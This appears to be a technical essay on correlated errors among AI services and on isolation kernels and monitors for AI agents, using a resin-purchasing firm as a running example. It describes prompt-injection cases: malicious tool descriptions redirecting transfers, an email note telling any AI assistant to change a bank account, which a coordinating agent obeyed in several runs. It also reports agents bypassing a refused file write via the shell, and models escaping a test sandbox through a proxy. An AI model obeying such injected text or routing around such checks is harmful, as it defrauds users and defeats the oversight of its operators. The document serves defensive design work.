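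The firm can tell a shared error from one that has spread by asking each service the same question in a fresh context, with no messages from the others. If the Analyst now gets the resin price right, its earlier mistake came from the Reader. If all three services still misstate the fire standard, they had the error before they exchanged any messages. The two kinds of error also need different repairs. Correcting the Reader's summary fixes fault B, the wrong unit, but correcting the Reader's error about the fire standard does not correct the other two services.

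Some cases fall in between. For example, a false note in the shared memory store could mislead all three services and give their failures a common cause, but the firm could block it by closing a channel. Discussion doesn't help much with a shared error either, since agents tend to reinforce a mistake that most of them already hold.

### What a vote is worth

Voting is the usual defence against a component that errs by itself. Suppose each of the three services judges whether a certificate meets the standard, each is wrong 10% of the time, and the firm goes with the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two services err or when all three do:

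3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028.

The vote reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. Now suppose half of each service's error rate comes from one common cause. On 5% of certificates the cause is present and all three services are wrong. On the other 95%, each service errs separately with a probability of 5%, so the majority is wrong with probability

0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00725 ≈ 0.057.

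That is 5.7%, about twice the rate for independent errors. Each service now errs 9.75% of the time. If each erred exactly 10% of the time, the result would be 5.8%. Safety engineers call the shared fraction, here one half, the beta factor. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat describe the beta-factor model as the de facto choice for modelling common-cause failures, because the safety standard IEC 61508 considers it.

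| Number of voters | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| Very many | Almost 0% | 5.0% |

Extra voters remove the separate errors but not the shared ones. Shared errors also make unanimity much weaker evidence that an answer is correct. Three independent services would all be wrong on one certificate in 1,000, whereas these three are all wrong on one in 20.

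### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers had hoped that separate teams writing the same program would make independent errors. In this approach, called N-version programming, several versions run on the same input and a voter takes the majority result. The Airbus A310's slat and flap controls used two programs. So did railway signals in the Gothenburg area, which turned red if the programs disagreed. Some advocates thought each version could be less reliable than a program running alone would need to be, and one suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists.

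All of this depended on separately written programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, nine in Virginia and 18 in California, each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Every program had to pass 200 test cases before the experiment began. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

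Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But there were 1,255 cases on which more than one program failed, about ten times the 127 or so expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of those cases.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, a program can tell that three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, but more than one student forgot the 180° case. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. In a preliminary analysis, the researchers found that the shared faults all involved programs from both universities, so contact between classmates can't explain them. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers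 and tests may catch random slips more readily than shared misconceptions.

The result annoyed the method's supporters, among them Algirdas Avižienis, who later helped write the standard definitions of fault, error and failure. He and his former students objected that the programs were small, that the students who wrote them had followed no proper development method, and that the testing was inadequate. In the critics' own study, the six teams had hardly ever made identical mistakes. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' earlier studies. They also pointed out that the critics' latest study had counted identical faults without testing whether the programs failed at the same time, although different faults can also make programs fail on the same input. A NASA study of 20 programs,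 in which one of the critics took part, had reached the same conclusion about independence as Knight and Leveson.

The reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence. Voting still reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and they never said it was useless. A single program failed on about seven cases in 10,000, while groups of three failed on about four in 100,000, roughly 18 times less often. If failures had been independent, the groups would have failed on about one case in a million. For life-critical systems, which need failure rates too low for any practical test to measure, Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at all.

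### How often language models make the same mistake

The 27 students worked alone and chose their own reference books, whereas developers of language models draw on much of the same public text. One would therefore expect their models to share more errors, and they do share many. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two large sets of multiple-choice results. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one set (349 models, 12,032 questions) and 60% in the other (71 models, 14,042 questions). Random choice among the wrong answers would give 13% and 33%. Those baselines are a little low because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but a tempting wrong option looks the same in the results as a shared misconception.

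Models from the same company agreed in error more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with accuracy across 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for the agreement accurate models would reach by chance. Harder questions explained little of the trend. Better models still make fewer mistakes, so the number of shared mistakes can fall as models improve, but a second model becomes less likely to expose a mistake by disagreeing.

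The models in these studies are now old. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The rate predicted from how often pairs of models failed together was 2.3%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 8%. Whatever the exact rate, voting can't produce a right answer when every model is wrong, and comparing models in pairs may not reveal how often that happens.

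The closest match to fault D in this research comes from a test of legal knowledge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so most of the vote's errors were on questions that some model had answered correctly.

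### Judges that share the error they are judging

A judge that makes the same mistake as the service it grades will mark that mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider, and underrated models more accurate than itself. In the resin buyer's case, a judge with the old fire standard in its weights would approve the Analyst's mistake and might mark down a service that applied the new edition.

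Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. The correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had scored ten percentage points higher on the multiple-choice version. The researchers could not make a model less similar to the judge without also changing its abilities, so they did not show that similarity caused the higher scores.

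A panel of judges reduces the problem less than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to only about 2.2 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and people often disagree about such sentences, so a few of these errors may be defensible readings, but it is hard to believe that most are.

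### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Services can also come to share a trait because one model produced another's training data, even if the data never mentions the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in 2025. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love owls, then ask it to continue short lists of numbers.
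2. Software discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
3. A student, which starts as a copy of the same base model, trains on the remaining lists without ever receiving the instruction about owls.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often names the owl.

Cloud and colleagues proposed that this happens because the two models start with the same weights. The teacher's fondness for owls slightly changes which numbers it tends to write. Training the student to write the same numbers changes its weights in a way that also makes it more like the teacher in other respects. In a model with different starting weights, the same change would have different effects.

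The evidence mostly suggests that subliminal learning doesn't strictly require a shared starting model but is usually faint without one. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), students based on the same small model as their teacher became more likely to name the target animal, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among the runs that beat every control. When the two models had different starting weights and their original training data came in a different order, fewer runs beat every control and the median gain was only 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between two unrelated model families.

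Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a small add-on. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole model, and usually faded when the student's standing instructions changed between training and testing. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher. The student with the smallest add-on then named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully trained one. But with far more data they got transfer with full training too, and Tang and colleagues saw it in a fully trained small model. "Artifact" therefore seems too strong, although the effect clearly depends on how developers train the model.

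Filtering training data by content did not prevent the effect in these experiments. The filter let only numbers through, and no list of numbers is about owls. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random ones that kept only the frequency of each number, and in one family of models this preserved 40% to 92% of the effect. The signal was in the statistics of the whole collection, so a reader checking one list at a time would not see it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) likewise warns that harmless-looking data can get past checks on its meaning. The picture is less clear for ordinary prose, because later work on a related experiment found traces of the trait that people and language models could often spot.

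None of this happens when the Buyer reads a message, because a price of 8.82 enters its context window without changing its weights. The students, by contrast, were trained on thousands of examples. Most of the traits were also fondness for an animal, which is quite different from a false belief about flame tests. The risk arises if the firm later trains the Analyst and the Buyer on the Reader's saved output to make them cheaper or faster. That training would create a common cause of errors, and a numbers-only format would not prevent it.

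### What diversity can and can't buy

The obvious remedy is to run the three services on different models. It helps, but less than one might hope, and Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why. If two models each accept a false claim with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the probability that both accept it is

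p² + ρ p (1 − p).

Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open models from five families. Choosing the second model from a different family reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. For two services that each accept 10% of false claims, this would reduce the rate of shared errors from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each service's error rate at the original correlation would reduce it to 2.0%. The measured benefit of using different families was smaller. The researchers used two methods to read each model's verdicts from its internal activity. When the families differed, shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% by one method and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% by the other. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a firm should measure the pair it intends to use and pay less attention to who made the models.

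A different model may also be a worse one. Chen found that a diverse group of models beats repeated answers from similar models of equal quality, but that combining models rarely beats the best single model on tasks with checkable answers. Using several models also costs more. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) says that N independent versions of a program cost about N times as much as one. Language models have made writing the versions much cheaper, but a firm that consults three models on every offer still pays for all three, and three providers may see its documents.

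Diversity is more useful if the firm treats disagreement as an alarm, as the Gothenburg signals did, instead of counting votes. In the earlier example with half the errors shared, suppose the Buyer may order only if all three services agree that the certificate is valid, or if a person has looked into the disagreement. A person would have to check the roughly 13.5% of certificates on which the services disagreed, and the services would still be unanimously wrong on 5%.

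Gorbett and colleagues tested a way to catch some of that remainder without knowing the right answers. They asked the models about each claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. This exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, after a correction for their tendency to say yes. But a service that consistently treats the old fire standard as current will accept the old rule and reject the new one, so the test will miss its error.

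A different source would help more with Fault D than a different model. The firm can give one service the current edition of the standard and have it quote the required thickness, which ordinary software then compares with the certificate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* similarly concludes that reliability has to come from better models or from grounding them in sources, because consensus won't provide it. The new source can also become a common cause of error. If someone buys the wrong edition and all three services read it, they will again agree on the wrong thickness, and adding more models from other companies won't help if they read the same edition.

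Knight and Leveson observed that hardware designers look for ways all their components could fail together and change the designs accordingly, rather than leaving diversity to chance. The resin buyer's firm could make a modest start by writing a few hundred questions with known answers, weighted towards rules that have changed recently, and counting the questions that every candidate model gets wrong. The firm needs a document or a person for the subject of each of those questions, because none of its models can correct the others.

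## What a partitioning kernel for AI services would have to guarantee

A partitioning kernel can control what each service reads, which services it can message and which of its actions take effect. Neither the kernel nor anything else the resin buyer's firm puts between its three services can correct a belief that all three hold. Security engineers would judge the kernel as a reference monitor, a program that checks every access other programs attempt. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson set three requirements for reference monitors: nothing may bypass the monitor, nothing may tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify.

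### How today's agents measure up

*Ring-0 by Default* takes 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looks for a counterpart to each inside AI agents. Only 11 carry over intact, and 65 are missing. Most of the missing ones are protections, such as resource quotas, transactions the system can undo, and logs that the logged program can't change. Rules written into a model's prompt meet none of Anderson's demands, since injected text can override them and nobody can prove the model will follow them.

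The same work includes experiments on three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. A file write that the file tool refused still succeeded through the command line, because the check applied only to that tool, not to the whole process. When a session resumed, all three agents loaded a forged entry from the saved transcript as a user message.

A monitor that has to understand text is unlikely to be small. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes an agent operating system whose trusted part includes two language-model classifiers, one for incoming content and one for proposed actions. The paper concedes that the trusted part is large, and that the guarantees hold only if agents have no other route to models, tools and storage, such as an old password or direct access to the disk.

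### What the kernel has to mediate

A partitioning kernel on an aircraft mediates access to memory, processor time, devices and messages. A kernel for AI services must also mediate everything that can enter a service's context window, because any of it can change what the service does next.

A model reads tool descriptions before it uses any tool, but they are easy to overlook because they look like documentation. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) tested a time-telling tool whose description included an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency transfers whenever the model used a separate, legitimate wallet tool. In another kind of attack, a weather tool behaves normally for a few calls, then its description changes to include a request for secret keys. The kernel should therefore treat a description as a message from the tool's author, and block the tool if the text changes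 after approval.

Memory stores need checks on both reads and writes. So do saved transcripts, settings and add-on skills, which a later service may read as instructions. Reported times also need checks, because the three coding agents accepted whatever time a tool reported, and a false time might make an expired approval look current.

Terminal commands are harder to mediate than tool calls. A call such as "place order" names its target, but a command may run a script whose contents determine what happens. *Tether* (2026), a formally verified policy engine for agents that use a terminal, treats this ambiguity as one of two basic obstacles. The resin buyer's firm can avoid this problem by not giving any of its services a terminal.

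A single weak route can defeat all the other checks. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) reports that OpenAI models escaped their test environment in July 2026 through a flaw in its only way out, a proxy for software downloads.

### Guarantees that need no judgement of meaning

A kernel could provide six guarantees without interpreting any message:

- Private state: No service can read or change another service's context, memory or credentials, except over a permitted channel.
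- Fixed budgets: Each service has set limits on computing and on the messages it sends, and no other service can use up its share.
- Listed channels: Information passes from one service to another only if the designers have listed that sender and receiver as a pair.
- Lasting labels: Everything a service writes carries the label of the least trusted item in its context, and keeps it through summaries and storage until someone endorses it.
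- Complete withdrawal: When someone withdraws a message, no service can read anything derived from it, and the kernel reports every action that relied on it.
- Recorded origins: For any two services, the operator can look up which models, training data and documents they share.

Alhindi has built the closest system so far to one with such a kernel. In it, a team of five AI agents pays a small firm's invoices. Each agent and each tool runs in its own seL4 partition and can access only what the designers allowed. When an agent calls a tool, the kernel gives the tool a number that identifies the caller. The agent can't change this number, so a hijacked email agent can't pose as the approval agent.

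In a separate test on banking and Slack tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded 48% of the time when an agent could call every function and 7% of the time when the kernel allowed only the functions the task needed. About half of the attacks that still succeeded sent money to the attacker through the function the agent needed to pay the user's bill. The 7% is a best case, because Alhindi took each list of functions from the benchmark's own solutions, whereas a real designer has to grant access before knowing the task. Without attacks, the share of tasks completed fell from 68% to 58%. With only 37 tasks, that difference was not statistically significant, but a firm would notice it if it held up.

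The prototype's protections for private state and its budgets don't extend to the language model. The agents reach the model through a relay outside the kernel. This relay handles every conversation and holds the key to the model provider's account. The kernel limits each agent to 20 milliseconds of processor time per period and counts a tool's work against the agent that called it, but it doesn't limit the tokens an agent uses at the provider. To stop Fault A, the Reader's loop, the firm would need a limit at the relay too. seL4's proofs also don't cover the prototype, because it is a debug build on emulated hardware.

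A firm that measures only completed tasks may be tempted to weaken the protection of private state. *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a shared memory for AI agents with and without its permission filter. Removing the filter raised the success rate from 95.0% to 96.0%, but every observed attempt at an unauthorised read then succeeded.

### From pairs of services to paths

Avionics engineers write the list of channels as a matrix. The ARINC 653 standard for partitioned aircraft computers has a formal counterpart in *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025), where each entry states how one partition may send information to another. The formal work exposed two violations of the flow rules, which the researchers corrected. A matrix for the resin buyer could look like this, with the memory store as a component of its own:

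| Sender | To the Reader | To the Analyst | To the Buyer | To the memory store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | – | Price form | Nothing | Supplier notes |
| Analyst | Nothing | – | Recommendation | Nothing |
| Buyer | Nothing | Nothing | – | Nothing |
| Memory store | Supplier notes | Supplier notes | Nothing | – |

The Reader can't write to the Buyer here, but a supplier's words can still reach the Buyer if the Analyst repeats them. The firm therefore has to check paths as well as pairs. Alhindi does this with a rule of thumb from Meta, the Rule of Two. Under this rule, one agent may have any two of the following but never all three: untrusted input, access to private data, and the power to change things or send them out. Let R(U) be the set of agents that untrusted text can reach, directly or through other agents, and R(P) the set that private data can reach. A team breaks the rule if

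R(U) ∩ R(P) contains an agent that can change something or send something out.

Each of the five invoice agents followed the rule on its own, but together they broke it. To see whether this mattered, Alhindi sent the team an email from a supplier's usual address with a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. The note reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and in seven of those the coordinator changed the account. No money was lost, because the agents had approved each invoice with the old account before the change. The next payment, however, would have gone to the wrong account. The kernel blocked none of this because every message used a permitted channel.

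### Labels and withdrawal

A label is of little use if it disappears when a model rewrites the text. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, call this loss provenance laundering. For example, a model may summarise a document's guess as if it were established, and later services may then base their analysis and advice on it. *MemLineage* (2026) attaches signed labels and a record of ancestry to the memories that models write, and no attack succeeded in its three simulated workloads. A mathematical bound for paraphrased text is still future work. A kernel can avoid guessing which sources a model used by treating everything in the context window as a source.

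Withdrawal follows the same records in the other direction. Write x → y if a service had x in its context when it wrote y. If m is a bad message, the kernel has to withdraw

D(m) = {y : m → … → y},

which is everything that descends from m in one or more steps. Suppose somebody notices on Friday that the Reader's price was per pound. D(m) includes the Reader's note in the memory store, the Analyst's recommendation and the Buyer's order. The kernel can block the note and the recommendation, but if the firm has already paid, it can only report the order. If the Analyst handled 20 offers in one context, the kernel may also withdraw many sound recommendations. A fresh context for each purchase would reduce this waste.

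Existing memory systems often fail at a much simpler task. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five of them an old company policy and its replacement. Two systems, one with a non-default setting, marked the old policy as revoked but still returned it, and always ranked it first. Agents using these two systems took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling the agents to disregard outdated facts reduced this only to 37.2%, whereas filtering out revoked records reduced it to zero.

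The filter worked because the old policy was already marked. When the researchers announced the change in ordinary prose, three of the five systems never recorded that the old policy had lapsed. A filter can block marked records mechanically, but recognising that one text replaces another takes judgement, so the order to withdraw a text should come from a person or a separate check.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a withdrawal reaches derived records. Their system blocked all 450 simulated actions that should have stopped after a withdrawal, while a version that checked only each record's own data allowed 39.3% of them. The tasks were synthetic and the store started afresh for each one, so the result may not hold for months-old notes. *memorywire* (2026) describes a test with 30 planted entries, some of them plausible false facts. Rollback and records of origin worked best for recovery.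 Detectors that inspect content scored 0.036, where 0 is the score for doing nothing and 1 is full recovery.

Withdrawal may have to go beyond the memory store. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also includes skills, user profiles, shared files and changes to the model itself. If the firm has trained the Analyst on the Reader's saved output, removing a bad batch could require restoring an earlier version of the Analyst.

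A kernel can record which model and documents each service uses. If an outside company trained the model, the firm has to rely on what that company discloses about the training text. The firm can use this record of origins to judge how much weight to give the services' agreement, but the record doesn't prevent errors by itself.

### Guarantees that need a formal specification

Two further guarantees depend on rules that people have to write in a form that software can check:

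- Fixed formats: A message on a critical channel reaches its receiver only if it fits a format that the designers defined in advance.
- Conditional actions: A consequential action takes effect only if a stated condition, based on records that the kernel can trust, is true at that moment.

In the invoice team, Alhindi replaced the email agent with a small program that extracts only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier in a fixed format. In 40 more runs, the malicious note never reached an agent. This worked because the team needed only those four facts. If an agent has to summarise a customer's complaint, Alhindi suggests limiting its access to private data or its power to act.

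A kernel can enforce conditions on actions regardless of what the language model does. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves this for a monitor that intercepts every effect and correctly identifies each one. The kernel also has to update its records in the right order. *Agenra* (2026) uses up an approval before the tool runs, so if a Buyer submitted the same order twice, the second would have no approval left. Its formally verified core checks only that an approval exists, not whether the reviewer was right to give it.

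A monitor that must allow or refuse an action at once may lack the evidence to decide. *Kairos* (2026) instead holds proposed effects in a staging area and checks them before they become final. The resin buyer's kernel could hold an order until the supplier had sent its own total. If the kernel then refused the order, it would have to notify the Buyer, which might otherwise carry on as if the resin were coming.

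### What no boundary provides

No boundary can guarantee that a message is true, that it includes everything the receiver needs, that a person approved an order wisely, or that two services make independent mistakes. The table shows how much of each fault remains.

| Fault | Most useful guarantees | What the kernel can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: The Reader's loop | Fixed budgets | Keep the Analyst and the Buyer running | The Reader is stuck and its summary is missing |
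| B: The wrong unit | Fixed formats, complete withdrawal | Require a unit, and trace the price once someone finds the mistake | The kernel can't detect the mistake |
| C: The false approval | Conditional actions, lasting labels | Refuse any order without a matching entry in finance's table | A supplier may trick a clerk into making the entry |
| D: The shared false belief | Recorded origins | Show that the services share a model | All three services still hold the belief |

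### Three designs and a survey

Several research groups have proposed parts of such a kernel. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places a second language model between an agent and its tools. AgentBound (Bühler and colleagues) confines each tool server, a program that gives agents access to tools. Trinity, a design by Bhattarai and Vu, combines an action gate, labels on data, and separate components for reading and acting.

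| Design | What it mediates | What it trusts | Is the checker a language model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentVisor | Each tool call an agent proposes | The checking model, the developer's instructions and a cleaned-up history | Yes |
| AgentBound | Tool servers' access to files, networks and secrets | The Docker container software, Linux and the approved permissions | No, though a language model can draft the permissions |
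| Trinity | Tool calls and movements of labelled data | A parser, policy engine, labeller, tool adapters and log | No |

AgentVisor checks whether the tool suits the assistant's role, whether the call serves the user's goal, and whether details such as the recipient match the request. Its checker never receives raw outside content. If a call fails a check, the agent gets an explanation and one chance to revise it. Ying and colleagues report that attacks succeeded 0.65% of the time overall and that task completion fell by an average of 1.45 percentage points. For an agent on GPT-4o, the success rate of the strongest attack hidden in outside content fell from 45.14% to 0.69%. When there was no attack, tasks took about 1.4 times as long with AgentVisor as without it.

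AgentVisor doesn't fully mediate even tool calls, because the revised call runs without a second check. Its tests used hand-written attacks, some aimed at the checker. An automated attacker that keeps adapting, like the one that defeated Claude Sonnet 4.6, might do better. The checker also can't verify an approval, because it has no access to finance's records.

AgentBound gives each tool server a list of permissions, such as reading files or using the network, and the user approves the specific folders and addresses. A container then blocks everything else. Bühler and colleagues used language models to draft lists for 296 popular servers and sent 96 of the drafts to the servers' developers. Most developers never replied. Developers accepted 17 drafts and rejected 4. The container added at most 0.6 milliseconds to each operation on average, and up to about 0.4 seconds when a server started.

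In tests with malicious servers, AgentBound stopped attacks that needed access to forbidden files or addresses, including one by a map server that secretly switched to another address. It missed the attack in which the time tool's false description redirected a transfer, because the redirection required no extra permission. It would miss a wrong price from the Reader for the same reason.

Bhattarai and Vu claim that Trinity is sufficient for authorisation. Their theorem is that nothing a model writes can make a mediated tool carry out an action the policy denies, provided the gate is deterministic, correctly implemented, independent of any language model and impossible to bypass. The theorem is true but follows almost directly from its assumptions, and the hard part is meeting them and writing the policy. In Trinity, the component that proposes actions also reads untrusted documents. A supplier's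 email could therefore lead it to propose a bad purchase, and the gate would allow the purchase if it complied with the policy.

The researchers accept this limit and distinguish authorisation from overall safety. They are less careful when they say that Trinity keeps untrusted inputs from directly affecting an agent's conclusions, because the component that analyses the evidence reads those inputs. They set targets, including no forbidden tool calls, fewer than 5% wrongly blocked actions and a typical delay below 50 milliseconds, but report no measurements.

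Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, offer a way to classify failures and do not propose a monitor. Their survey places five boundaries around an agent: with its user, its tools, the execution of its actions, other agents and the outside environment. Each connection has a contract

Γ = (T, A, C, S),

which sets the trust, authority, capabilities and stored state that may cross it. A transfer violates isolation only if it exceeds the contract, and the survey classifies each failure by the first contract it breaks. If the Buyer treats a supplier's claim as finance's permission, the claim has gained authority it should not have. But a wrong price from the Reader has exactly the trust and authority the firm intended, so Fault B breaks no contract, and neither does Fault D.

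The survey finds that research on isolation between agents and on recovery of stored state is less systematic than research on attacks by users or through outside content. It recommends testing whether records of origin survive summarising and retrieval. A kernel would need those records to survive for both labels and withdrawal.

### An AI version of the Gold Standard

Rushby's Gold Standard asks a shared computer to confine faults as well as separate computers would. A version for AI services could say that a fault in one service must not affect another service through

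- hardware, time or budgets that they share,
- any path that is not on the list of channels, or
- the content of messages on listed channels.

A kernel can come close to meeting the clauses on shared resources and unlisted paths, although timing channels remain a problem. The clause on content fails. Let f(p) be the Analyst's choice when the Reader reports a price of p dollars per kilogram and the rival charges $6.00. If the Reader turns a true price of $8.82 into $4.00, an unaffected Analyst must choose as it would have done without the mistake, so

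f(4.00) = f(8.82).

But the Analyst should choose the supplier when it really charges $4.00 and the rival when the supplier charges $8.82, which requires f(4.00) ≠ f(8.82). An Analyst that knows the price only from the Reader can't meet both requirements, even if the two services run in different buildings. Fault D violates no part of the standard, because no service passed the false belief to another.

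*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) makes a weaker comparison, between an AI agent and a reference agent under the same monitor. In *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), the reference agent follows a fixed plan. Most findings of insecurity there involve a call that injected text triggers and the monitor allows, but the reference agent can't make. This comparison would expose an email that gets the Buyer to pay an unplanned invoice. It could still miss a badly chosen supplier, because a reference agent planning to buy the cheapest resin might place the same order after reading a different email.

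The firm could replace the clause on content with one it can test. If M is the set of messages that a channel's format permits, then

for every m in M, the receiver's actions after m must meet the stated conditions.

Developers can check this by replacing the Reader with a stub that sends every permitted message. The Buyer might still pay nearly 50% too much for resin, but it could not spend more than $50,000 a month or place an order without a matching entry in finance's table.
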